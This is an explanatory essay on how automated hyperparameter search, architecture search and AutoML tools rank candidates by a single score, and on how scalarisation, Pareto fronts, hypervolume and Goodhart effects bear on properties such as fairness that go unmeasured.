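# Automated hyperparameter and architecture search and the pull towards a single objective

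## How automated search chooses a model

Hyperparameter optimisation uses software to choose a machine-learning model's hyperparameters, which are settings that ordinary training does not adjust. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Architecture search uses related software to choose the structure of a neural network. AutoML usually refers to tools that automate these choices together, often along with data preparation. These tools try many candidates and have to rank them, usually by a single number. This makes the search simple to run, but it raises the question of what happens to the properties of a model that the number does not measure.

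Suppose a bank wants to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks. Researchers often study this problem with the German Credit data, a public dataset of 1,000 rows with 20 features each, according to *Software Engineering for Fairness* (2019). In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) tuned several types of model on it, including the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They randomly assigned 70 per cent of the rows to a training set and the other 30 per cent to a validation set, which is kept out of training and used to score each model the search tries. If the bank's team does the same with a random forest, training determines which tests each tree applies to an applicant, but someone has to set the trees' maximum depth, a hyperparameter, beforehand.

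The search software proposes a depth and a few other settings, trains a forest on the 700 training rows, measures the share of the 300 validation rows the forest classifies correctly, and keeps the settings if they beat the best so far. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) write the task as minimising f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V), where λ is the list of hyperparameters, A the training procedure, D the training data and V the validation data. M is the performance metric, which takes a trained model and the validation data and "returns a scalar value" (a single number).

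The separate validation set matters because a deep enough tree can memorise its training rows and score almost perfectly on them. The team also can't leave the hyperparameters to be set by training. Many training objectives include a penalty on complexity, and if training also set the strength of that penalty, it would always end up with the weakest setting available. The winning model's validation score is somewhat inflated because the search selected the model for that score, so a careful team keeps a third portion of the data, the test set, for a final check.

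The loop has no information about who the misclassified applicants are. Perrone and colleagues warn that a classifier tuned only for accuracy may unfairly rate some groups of applicants as high risks, and an ordinary search does not detect this. If one forest is right about 231 of the 300 applicants and another is right about 230, the search keeps the first, even if the first turns down creditworthy women far more often.

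### What each method does with the score

Random search makes the least use of the score. It draws settings from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results, and uses the score only at the end to pick the best one. This works better than one might expect because often only a few hyperparameters matter. If three matter and half the range of each is good, a random draw has a 1/8 chance of landing in the good half of all three. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that 23 draws then give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, regardless of how many irrelevant hyperparameters there are.

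Bayesian optimisation also uses past scores to choose which setting to try next. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, fitted a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ for any untried setting. Their search then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best error so far, counting a trial that doesn't beat it as zero. This equals σ(γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), where γ = (best error − μ)/σ and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. It is high where the predicted error is low and also where the uncertainty is large. Snoek and colleagues then accounted for training time by choosing the setting with the greatest expected improvement per second, which combines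 improvement and time into a single number to maximise.

Successive halving saves computation by scoring candidates before they have finished training. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave every candidate the same small budget, dropped the worse half, and repeated this until one remained. With 16 candidates and a budget of 64 passes through the data, the first round gives each candidate one pass, the second gives the eight survivors two more each, the third gives four survivors four more each, and the last gives two finalists eight more each. The winner gets 15 passes in total, where an equal split would have given it four. Jamieson and Talwalkar typically reached comparable accuracy ten times faster than with baseline methods. Stopping trials early can eliminate a candidate that starts slowly before its strengths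 appear. Discarded candidates also never become finished models, so nobody can go back later and measure qualities the score leaves out, such as fairness.

The first well-known form of architecture search used the score as a reward. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others piece by piece, choosing the filter height, filter width, number of filters and other settings for each layer. They trained each design for 50 passes over 45,000 small photographs, measured its accuracy on 5,000 others, and adjusted the controller to make designs with high accuracy more probable. They trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors and tried 12,800 designs in all, which took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The best network had a test error of 3.65 per cent. It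 was also 1.05 times faster than the previous best network of similar design, evidently by luck, since speed played no part in the reward.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard scheme. Better candidates are more likely to become parents, the software recombines or randomly alters the parents to make offspring, and the score then influences which members of the enlarged population survive. Real and colleagues searched for architectures with a version that draws a network from the population and changes one element of its design.

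### Population-based training

As described, these methods all keep a candidate's settings fixed while it trains. Population-based training (PBT) changes the settings during training and also copies partly trained models. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), and their experiment on English-to-German translation shows the steps.

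1. Train. Thirty-two copies of a translation network trained side by side, each with its own learning rate and its own rates of dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training, to curb memorising).
2. Evaluate. The software scored the copies by BLEU, a measure of how far a machine translation overlaps with a human one, on a validation set.
3. Copy the better models. Every 2,000 training steps, each copy faced a randomly drawn rival. If a statistical test found the rival better, the weaker copy took over the rival's weights and hyperparameters.
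4. Perturb their settings. The software multiplied each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training went on from there.

Each run lasted 400,000 steps, so each copy went through about 200 rounds of comparison. BLEU on the test set rose to 22.65, from 22.30 for a heavily hand-tuned baseline. For game-playing agents, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a simpler rule: any agent in the bottom 20 per cent of the population copies one drawn from the top 20 per cent. Both rules select greedily, so populations of ten or fewer could get stuck on a model that did well early, and they tended to do worse. Populations of 20 to 40 gave consistent gains.

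These search methods are used because training cannot directly optimise metrics such as BLEU or accuracy. Training adjusts weights in small steps to lower a loss, so the loss must respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which these metrics do not. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore separate the function that training optimises from the metric "that we truly care to optimise", and offer PBT as a way to pursue that metric directly. The metric can be anything the software can compute, though they add that it ought to correlate with the training function.

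"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" uses a toy problem to show how the objective used in training can differ from the one we want to maximise. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), which peaks at 1.2 when x and y are both zero, but training can only use 1.2 − (ax² + by²), where a and b are hyperparameters. Two models start at x = y = 0.9. One has a = 1 and b = 0, so training shrinks only x, and the other has the reverse. Run separately, each ends with a score near 0.4 on the true objective. With population based training (PBT), the weaker model copies the better one every four steps and slightly perturbs a and b, and the pair reaches the true peak.

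This is an argument for using a selection metric, since here selection corrects for what the training function misses. But it can correct only for what the metric measures. If the aim had included a third variable that neither function measured, that variable would have improved only by chance. When Jaderberg and colleagues tuned image generators, they selected on one version of a standard quality score and reported another, because selecting on the reported version might have overfitted the models to it.

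### Loss, metric and behaviour

People use the word "objective" for the loss, the metric, and sometimes what the finished system does. It helps to distinguish between these three.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the training loss. If the bank's model were a neural network, the loss would probably be cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Franceschi and colleagues note that minimising the number of errors directly is intractable even for simple linear classifiers. The search ranks candidates by the selection metric, here accuracy on the 300 validation rows. The behaviour of the finished system is everything it does in use, including whom it turns down, how it treats an applicant unlike any in the data, and how long it takes to answer.

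If one of these levels uses a single number, little follows about the others. A loss with a complexity penalty already adds two scores together, and Karl and colleagues point out that this is a simple scalarisation, meaning a rule that turns several scores into one. Selection only decides which trained models are kept, so a network kept for its BLEU score need not contain anything like a goal of raising BLEU. How much a single metric leaves out also depends on the task. When DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo, the metric was the win rate against a fixed version of the program, and tuning raised this from 50 to 66.5 per cent. Winning is nearly all that anyone wants from a Go program, but few people would say that accuracy is nearly all they want from a lender.

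### Ranking on more than one aim

Suppose the bank's team now records a second score for each model, the gap between the share of men and the share of women that the model rates as good risks. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Gap between men and women (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 12 points |
| B | 77% | 4 points |
| C | 74% | 1 point |
| D | 75% | 6 points |

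One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Model B dominates D because it is both more accurate and more even-handed, so on these two aims there is no reason to choose D. None of A, B and C dominates another. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by one point and narrows the gap by eight, while moving from B to C lowers accuracy by three more points and narrows the gap by another three. These three models form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. A search on accuracy alone returns A without showing users B.

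The front depends on what the team measures. If the team added speed as a third aim and D were the fastest of the four, B would no longer dominate D, and D would join the front. Any property that nobody records is left out of the search, whether the search uses one score or two.

A single score is convenient because each method above has a step that needs candidates in order: the best so far, the worse half, the bottom 20 per cent. A single score always provides that order, apart from ties, whereas dominance leaves A, B and C unranked, so "the worse half" of these four models has no definite meaning. The team must then either scalarise, which means deciding how many points of accuracy a point of the gap is worth, or accept a set of models and let people choose among them. Karl and colleagues argue that a single obvious metric is rare in real applications. In a medical test, for instance,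 missing a sick patient is usually much worse than alarming a healthy one, but plain accuracy counts both mistakes equally. Karl and colleagues nonetheless find that practitioners often neglect tuning for several objectives, which they attribute to a lack of knowledge and of ready software.

### Three claims to test

The worry that automated search pulls developers towards a single objective contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

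The first reason for the pull towards a single objective is that search tools take one number to optimise. This depends on what current software requires, what it does by default, and how people use it.

The second claim is that selection on one number neglects the properties it does not measure. This does not follow from the first claim, because other properties may rise along with the score, or vary independently of it, as the speed of Zoph and Le's network may have done. A team may also check them by hand before release. Testing the claim requires running searches with one objective and with several, then comparing the resulting models.

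The third claim is that the resulting systems are single-minded, meaning that their behaviour serves one aim and gives no weight to others that matter to people. This is by far the strongest of the three claims. A loan model that treats women unfairly because nobody measured the gap would support the claim about neglect, but it would not show that the model pursues accuracy, or anything else, at the expense of all other aims.

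## What is lost when several aims become one number

A search tool that accepts only one number can still serve several aims if someone combines them before the search starts. The bank's team could subtract some multiple of the gap between men and women from the accuracy, and use the result as the search objective. What is lost depends on how the team combines the scores and whether it knows which trade-off it wants. Properties left out of the number are a separate problem, which a short calculation can illustrate.

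### Three rules for combining scores

Karl and colleagues describe three common rules. Let c₁ to cₘ be a model's scores on m aims, arranged so that lower is better.

- The weighted sum: minimise w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ, where no weight w is negative.
- The Chebyshev rule: minimise the largest of w₁|c₁ − z₁|, …, wₘ|cₘ − zₘ|, where zᵢ is the best value any candidate reaches on aim i.
- The constraint method: minimise c₁ subject to c₂ ≤ ε₂, …, cₘ ≤ εₘ, where people set the limits ε in advance.

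The weighted sum lets a gain on one aim offset a loss on another at a fixed rate. The Chebyshev rule scores each model by its worst weighted shortfall, so a gain on another aim can't make up for it. The constraint method reduces every aim but one to pass or fail.

The four invented loan models from earlier are A (78 per cent accurate, gap of 12 points), B (77 and 4), C (74 and 1) and D (75 and 6). If the team counts each point of gap as a loss of w points of accuracy, A scores 78 − 12w, B scores 77 − 4w and C scores 74 − w. Model A scores highest when w is below 1/8, C when w is above 1, and B in between. D never scores highest, because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap.

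The Chebyshev rule compares each model with the best values, 78 per cent and 1 point. A falls short of them by 0 and 11, B by 1 and 3, and C by 4 and 0, so with equal weights the rule picks B. The constraint method also picks B if the team allows a gap of up to 5 points, but no model qualifies if the gap must be below 1 point. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which concerns the design of load-bearing structures, warns that such limits can leave a problem with no solution.

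### A balanced model that no weights select

In the bank example, each of the three undominated models is selected by some weight, but this isn't always so. Suppose a team wants a model for a phone and rescales accuracy and speed so that 1 is the best value among the candidates and 0 the worst. Model X is the most accurate and the slowest, with scores of (1, 0). Model Y is the fastest and the least accurate, with scores of (0, 1). Model Z scores (0.45, 0.45). Neither X nor Y dominates Z, because X is slower and Y is less accurate.

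If accuracy has a weight of w and speed a weight of 1 − w, X scores w, Y scores 1 − w, and Z scores 0.45 for every w. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so Z always loses. The Chebyshev rule instead compares each option's largest weighted shortfall from the best values, (1, 1). X and Y each fall short by 1 on one aim, while Z falls short by 0.55 on both, so Z wins for any weight on accuracy between about 0.36 and 0.64.

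Candidates that tie under a weighted sum lie on a straight line, and as that line moves in from the best corner, it touches X or Y before it reaches a dent in the front. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that Chebyshev-like rules replace the line with a sharp corner, which can reach into a dent. Algebraically, if each weight is 1 divided by an undominated model's shortfall on that aim (assuming it has some shortfall on each), the model's worst weighted shortfall is 1. A rival could match or beat that only by doing at least as well on every aim.

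The weighted sum has some justification here, because putting X on half the phones and Y on the other half would give an average of 0.5 on both aims, which is better than Z. But every owner would then have a phone that is either very slow or very inaccurate, and for many products a better average doesn't make up for that.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts* finds that trying more weights cannot overcome the limits of the weighted sum. The Chebyshev rule can still miss solutions in practice, because a search may fail to find the best model under the rule. In the reinforcement-learning tests of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), where software learned by trial and error, the rule found several solutions that linear weights missed, but not the whole front. A method that directly tracked undominated options found most of them.

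A weighted sum can reach the whole front if the scores are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) functions of the settings and the set of allowed settings is also convex. Tuning problems rarely meet these conditions, because many hyperparameters are whole numbers or categories, and scores jump between them.

The dent also depends on the units. If the phone team reported the square root of each score, X and Y would keep their ones and zeros, while Z would rise to (0.67, 0.67) and win under equal weights. The front would still contain the same three models, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each aim. Egele, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives*, ran into the reverse problem: taking logarithms, a common step in tuning, can turn a convex front into a dented one. They replaced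 each score with its rank among the scores so far, as a fraction between 0 and 1, which also stops a few extreme values from swamping the rest. Karl and colleagues report that most publications on tuning for several aims either ignore scale or handle it ad hoc.

It is less clear how often the dent in the front matters in practice. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act as an agent. On the SecRepoBench benchmark, the front held only two harnesses in early generations, and by the last generation one harness was best on both aims. A weighted sum can reach either point on a two-point front, and a single point leaves no trade-off to make. The convexity limit is a defect of the weighted sum, the most familiar rule, but it seems a weak explanation for neglect in general, because a team can switch to another rule that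 still gives the search one number.

### Setting the trade-off before or after the search

A defender of single-number search can go further and argue that if the team knows the trade-off it wants, it can write that trade-off as a formula. The team should then use the model that scores best under the formula, and finding a front of alternatives would be wasted effort.

Maher, Matache and colleagues built a tool at the investment firm BlackRock that combines several aims into one number (*A Light-Weight Multi-Objective Asynchronous Hyper-Parameter Optimizer*, 2022). The user gives each aim a target T, a limit L and a priority P. For a score u that should be low, the penalty is zero up to the target, P(u − T)/(L − T) between the target and the limit, and infinite beyond the limit. The tool adds up the penalties and searches for the smallest total.

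Suppose the bank sets a target of 80 per cent and a limit of 75 for accuracy, a target of 2 points and a limit of 10 for the gap, and a priority of 1 for both. A breaks the limit on the gap and C breaks the limit on accuracy. B's penalty is 0.6 for accuracy plus 0.25 for the gap, or 0.85 in total, and D's total is 1.5, so the tool would choose B. This method is much more expressive than a plain weighted sum, and its numbers are meaningful to the people who supply them.

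But the team has to supply six numbers before it has seen any models. Karl and colleagues answer the defence by pointing out that it is often unclear how to set a trade-off before the alternatives are known. A team that set a limit of 3 points on the gap would get model C, and would not learn that a limit of 4 points would have allowed model B, which is three points more accurate. The team might still prefer C, but it can't know that until it sees B.

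I think of this as a disagreement about people more than about mathematics — 

so a member of the bank's team might put it, and with some justice. Where a law fixes the largest permissible gap, or where both aims have a price in money, the trade-off exists before the search and one number is enough. Where people form their preferences by looking at real options, the formula is a guess. (Whether one number could express everything people want, even in principle, belongs to a debate about reward that a later section covers.)

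The alternative is to search first and choose afterwards. A priori methods set the trade-off before the search, while a posteriori methods return a set of models for people to choose from. The tool that Maher and colleagues built can do both. Its trade-off mode covers two or three aims and sorts past trials into levels. The first level holds the models that no other model dominates, the second holds those that no other model dominates once the first level is removed, and so on. The tool also stores every score separately, so users can re-rank past trials if their priorities change.

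A team can also get a set of models by running a single-number search many times with different weights, but evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced models. If the bank tried rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points of accuracy per point of gap, it would get model B four times. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how fast the solution moves along the front as the weight changes, then placing more weights where it moves quickly. Egele and colleagues warn that clustered results can give users a biased picture of the trade-off.

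### Hypervolume

A search that returns a set of models needs a way to judge whether one set is better than another. The usual measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the set dominates, measured from a reference point worse than every model of interest.

For the bank, let the reference point be 70 per cent accuracy and a gap of 15 points. Model B is 7 points better on accuracy and 11 points better on the gap, so it dominates a rectangle of area 77. The rectangles for A and C have areas of 24 and 56. The three rectangles overlap and together cover an area of 92. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. Removing B would reduce the total area to 68, while removing A would reduce it only to 89.

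Hypervolume is useful because a set that dominates another always has the larger value. But it still depends on a choice about what matters. If the team moved the reference gap from 15 points to 12, A's rectangle would have no height, so A would contribute nothing. A change of units can also make one aim count for much more than another when the software compares sets. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of aims.

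Hypervolume is a single number, but it scores a set of models. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves that hypervolume equals a constant times the average, over random weights, of the best score in the set under a Chebyshev-like rule. Fixed weights steer the search towards one part of the front, but choosing new random weights at every step of an otherwise ordinary single-number search leads towards the whole front. A search tool can therefore still rank models by a single number without having a single fixed aim.

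### What selection does to an unmeasured property

None of these rules helps with a property that nobody scores. To see what happens to it, let M be a candidate's score on the metric and P its value on the unmeasured property. Express both in standard deviations from the average candidate, with higher being better. If M and P are jointly normal with correlation r, then

P = rM + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E is a standard normal quantity independent of M. The search draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest M. The choice depends only on M, so it carries no information about E, and E still averages zero for the winner. The winner's average value of P is therefore r times its average value of M.

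*The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) derives the same result for a researcher who tries many statistical analyses and reports the one with the best score. The chance that n independent normal scores all fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, which gives an average maximum of about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The table shows the effect for 100 candidates. The correlation of 0.113 comes from architecture-search experiments described in a later section.

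| Correlation r | Average gain on the metric | Average change in the property | Chance that the winner is below average on the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | +1.25 | 8% |
| 0.113 | 2.5 | +0.28 | 39% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | 2.5 | −0.75 | 78% |

Suppose the standard deviation among the bank's candidates is 2 points for accuracy and 3 points for the gap. The most accurate of 100 candidates would then be about 5 points more accurate than average. With a correlation of 0.113 between accuracy and even-handedness, its gap would be less than 1 point narrower.

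Extending the search from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the property's average gain only from 0.28 to 0.37 standard deviations. An average gain of one standard deviation would require more than 10¹⁷ candidates, compared with four if the search ranked candidates on the property itself.

The same formula can be applied to a combined score. If the team measured the property and ranked candidates on the unweighted sum of M and P, M and P would each have a correlation of about 0.75 with the sum, so the best of 100 candidates would gain about 1.9 standard deviations on both. Compared with ranking on the metric alone, the team would lose about 0.6 standard deviations on the metric and gain about 1.6 on the property. On these assumptions, leaving a property out of the score does far more harm than combining it crudely.

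### Where the normal model fails

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution, as in random search. Picking the best gains less when the candidates resemble each other. Biau shows that when every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.5, the average gain is multiplied by √0.5, which here reduces it from 2.5 to about 1.8. Bayesian and evolutionary searches also break the assumption, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The average candidate improves as they run, so the final gain on the metric can exceed 2.5, and the effect on a correlated property can build up too.

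The metric is also only an estimate. With 300 validation rows and an accuracy of about 77 per cent, the standard error from chance is about 2.4 percentage points. Part of that error is common to all the models because they are scored on the same rows, so it does not affect which one is selected. The rest inflates the winner's score without improving the model or the property.

More seriously, the correlation r describes all the candidates, while selection concerns only the top few. With 100 candidates, the winner comes from the best 1 per cent of the distribution about 63 per cent of the time. Bad models are often bad at everything, which makes r positive overall. But along a Pareto front for two aims, a gain on one always comes with a loss on the other. A property can therefore rise with the metric among mediocre models but fall as the metric rises among the best ones, and a single correlation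 would not show this.

Research on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, suggests how much harm this can do. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the metric as the true goal plus a discrepancy. In the case they call benign, both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The goal then keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though its correlation with the metric fades among the top candidates. In another example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, and tends to be large where the goal is low. Stricter selection then drives the goal to its minimum.

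Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain how the tail of the scoring errors affects best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and software returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. If the errors are normally distributed, huge errors are so rare that a top score nearly always requires a good answer. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a top score is more likely to come from one huge error, so the selected answer is no better than average. When the worst answers have the most erratic scores, the selected answer can be worse than a random pick, even with normal errors.

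Tests on real data by Gui and colleagues suggest that such failures are uncommon but can be large. They examined 65 combinations of task and scoring model, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. With one scoring model, correctness was highest when the answer was chosen from two candidates and 5.9 percentage points lower when it was chosen from 32. The tests used answers from language models, not trained models in a hyperparameter search, so the failure rate may not carry over. But the results show that a good overall correlation does not rule out failures among the highest-scoring candidates.

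### Neglect and harm

A search neglects a property if the winner is about as good on it as the average random candidate, or better by far less than was possible. It harms the property if the winner is worse on it than the average random candidate. In the table, correlations of 0 and 0.113 lead to neglect, and −0.3 leads to harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

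Neglect can still hurt people. If the bank's average candidate model has a gap of 6 points, a search that ignores the gap will probably deliver a model with a gap close to that, which still hurts the women it turns down even though the search didn't widen the gap. But the distinction between neglect and harm matters for the remedy, because a longer search does no damage to a neglected property, whereas in a case of harm every improvement in the metric makes the property worse.

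Animal breeders also select on some traits and leave others out, and the omitted traits can hold steady or decline. In *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase*, a study of giant freshwater prawns, the genetic correlation between weight and survival was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.09, and selection for growth left survival almost unchanged. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* links the livestock industry's focus on profitable production traits to a decline in reproduction and welfare traits. Some of that harm came instead from inbreeding, which spread genetic defects because breeders used a few superior sires so heavily.

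Harm becomes likely when the measured and unmeasured properties compete for a scarce resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that optimises some of the attributes people care about, under a limit that all the attributes share. The paper proves that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

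One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The sum is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero, optimizing it raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each but lowers the sum to about 14.1.

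If accuracy comes mainly from larger networks and nobody scores speed, memory and running time could be the scarce resource in a model search. But the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof can keep moving towards any feasible state, whereas a random search can only pick from the candidates it has drawn. Under the normal model, even if the score and the unscored property had a correlation of −1, the best-scoring of 100 candidates would on average be only 2.5 standard deviations worse than the mean on that property.

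## What the tools ask for and what their users report

How much a search leaves out depends on what its score includes, and the software limits what users can include. Some tools accept only a metric from a fixed list. Others let users define the metric, and several accept more than one, though users often lose features they would normally have.

The table below compares nine tools. Two are part of SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for machine learning: a tuning service for teams that write their own training code, and Autopilot, which builds models automatically. Sweeps is the hyperparameter tuning feature of Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking experiments. AutoGluon is an open-source AutoML library, and Vertex AI Vizier is Google Cloud's tuning service. Optuna, Ax and Syne Tune are open-source tuning libraries. Ray Tune, also open source, spreads trials over many machines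 and can use Optuna to choose them.

| Tool | Objectives | Default, or what the user supplies | With more than one aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker tuning | One | The user names a metric and a direction | The user has to merge the aims into a custom metric |
| SageMaker Autopilot | One, from a fixed list | Depends on the task, e.g. F1 for two classes | No provision |
| Weights & Biases Sweeps | One | The user names a metric | The user logs a weighted sum |
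| AutoGluon | One | A built-in or custom score | The user has to merge the aims into a custom score |
| Vertex AI Vizier | One or more | The user lists the metrics | The service searches with random scalarisations |
| Optuna | One or more | One, unless the user lists several | Built-in early stopping and the single "best trial" are unavailable |
| Ray Tune with Optuna | One or more | One, unless the user lists several | Early stopping may fail, and users fetch the best result for one metric at a time |
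| Ax | One or more | One, with a separate configuration for several | Works in Ax, but not through Ray Tune |
| Syne Tune | One or more | Minimises unless told otherwise | Has schedulers for several objectives |

### Tools that accept one metric

According to AWS's *HyperParameterTuningJobObjective*, the reference page for SageMaker's tuning service, users must name one metric and choose whether to maximise or minimise it. The service then returns the training job with the highest or lowest value. Users can define their own metric, so the bank's team could have its code report accuracy minus half the gap between men and women, and tune on that.

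Autopilot doesn't allow this. AWS's *AutoMLJobObjective* lists the 17 metrics it accepts, all of which measure predictive quality rather than fairness, speed or size. For a problem with two classes, such as good and bad loan risks, the default is F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of cases labelled positive that really are positive) and R is recall (the share of real positives that the model finds). The default already combines two aims into one number, and the bank can't add a third, although it can still measure the gap on the model Autopilot produces.

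Sweeps also optimises a single metric. Weights & Biases' *Optimizing multiple metrics* recommends that users with several metrics log a weighted sum and use it as the objective. A weighted sum cannot reach solutions in a non-convex part of the Pareto front. But users calculate the logged number in their own code, so they could just as easily log a Chebyshev score or a total of penalties.

*X Hacking* (2024), a study of how analysts could misuse AutoML to find models whose explanations support a conclusion they already favour, includes a comparison of 13 tools. Eight did not support several objectives, among them AutoGluon, H2O and Microsoft's Azure AutoML. Four did and one had limited support. Of the eight, only AutoGluon accepted a custom objective. (The entry for SageMaker, a "no" on both counts, seems to describe Autopilot, since the tuning service does take custom metrics.)

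In that comparison, the two tools classed as tuning libraries, Ray Tune and Syne Tune, both accept several objectives, while only two of the 11 AutoML products do so without qualification. AutoML products are meant to remove the need for expertise, so the users most likely to meet this restriction are probably the least able to work around it. The difference may be fading, but slowly, since *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) still describes single-objective AutoML as "traditional" and multi-objective systems as "emerging".

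### Tools that accept several

In Vizier, each measurement of a trial can hold one or more metrics. For how it tunes several metrics at once, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Vizier overview* refers readers to the paper on random hypervolume scalarisations, which keep changing the weights on the metrics. A user can therefore get a range of models without choosing a trade-off.

Ax's source code has a separate configuration for multiple objectives, which includes a threshold for each one. These thresholds serve much the same purpose as the reference point in a hypervolume calculation. A tutorial from PyTorch, a software library in which many researchers build neural networks, uses Ax to search for an architecture with high validation accuracy and few parameters. SMAC3, another open-source tuner, can also handle several objectives, according to Nagappan's University of Cambridge slides, *Multi-Objective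 Bayesian Optimisation*.

Support for several objectives can disappear when people combine tools. Nagappan found that Ax could not optimise several objectives when Ray Tune ran the trials. Optuna could, but the usual early-stopping scheduler then failed. A team that needs many machines may therefore end up with one objective because two tools don't work together, even though each would do what the team wants in another setting.

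Syne Tune is the clearest counterexample to the claim that tools require one number. Its developers list multi-objective tuning, tuning under constraints and population-based training among its features, and it has schedulers written for several objectives. But more objectives are not always better. Optuna's developers recommend turning some objectives into constraints where possible. In Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, Google advises users of AlphaEvolve, its program-writing system, to use only about as many objectives as a human expert can grasp.

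### Why early stopping and "the best model" need a ranking

With one objective, an Optuna user's code can report a score at intervals during training, and a component called a pruner compares it with the scores of other trials at the same point. The median rule, for example, ends a trial whose score is worse than the median. If each trial has two scores, this rule no longer determines whether to end it, because a half-trained loan model may be better than the median on accuracy but worse on the gap.

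Optuna's developers have not chosen a rule for such cases. They warn in the documentation that pruners are for single-objective optimisation only, and the Japanese version still included this warning in April 2026. In a study with several objectives, the command that reports an intermediate score raises an error. Users who know of it can get round this with Shuhei Watanabe's add-on, *Multi-Metric Pruner* (latest version June 2026), which gives the pruner each trial's Pareto rank in place of a score.

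Losing early stopping can greatly increase the amount of training a search needs. In the earlier example of successive halving, training all 16 candidates for as long as the winner would have taken 240 passes through the data instead of 64. A team with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer one objective with early stopping to two objectives without it.

Ray Tune's *Running Tune experiments with Optuna* warns that its more sophisticated schedulers "typically expect a scalar score" and may not work correctly with several objectives. In *Use scheduler and search_alg with different metrics*, a user on Ray's forum tried to have Optuna search on a custom score while the scheduler stopped trials based on validation loss. With this setup, the scheduler can stop a trial for poor validation loss regardless of its custom score.

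To return "the best model", the software needs only a unique winner, not a full ranking, but dominance usually doesn't supply one. If an Optuna user asks for the single best trial in a multi-objective study, the software raises an error and refers the user to the command that returns the whole front. A leaderboard does need a full ranking. It can have a column for every metric, but its rows must be ordered by one of those columns or a combination of them.

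Sorting candidates by Pareto rank gives only a partial order, and it becomes less useful as the number of aims rises. Suppose that scores on different aims are independent and have no ties. Sort n candidates from best to worst on one aim. The k-th candidate is undominated if none of the k − 1 candidates above it beats it on all the remaining aims. By symmetry, the chance of this is the expected number of undominated candidates among k on the remaining aims, divided by k. The expected number with m aims is therefore

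E(n, m) = E(1, m − 1)/1 + E(2, m − 1)/2 + … + E(n, m − 1)/n,

where E(n, 1) = 1. For 30 candidates, this gives about 4 undominated candidates with two aims, 9 with three, 14 with four and 19 with five. With five aims, then, nearly two-thirds of the candidates would tie for first place, and a rule that drops the worse half could not separate them.

Optuna's tutorial on multi-objective optimization trains 30 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, and scores them on accuracy and on the number of arithmetic operations they need. Eight of the 30 are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other network does better on one score without doing worse on the other. That is twice the number expected if the two scores were independent, perhaps because the more accurate networks tend to need more operations.

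The tutorial's sample code then picks the most accurate of the eight. This only illustrates how to use the results, but it loses much of the benefit of having two objectives. Unless there is a tie, the most accurate trial is always on the front, so the code would have picked the same one from the full list of 30 by accuracy alone. The second objective therefore affected only which networks the search tried.

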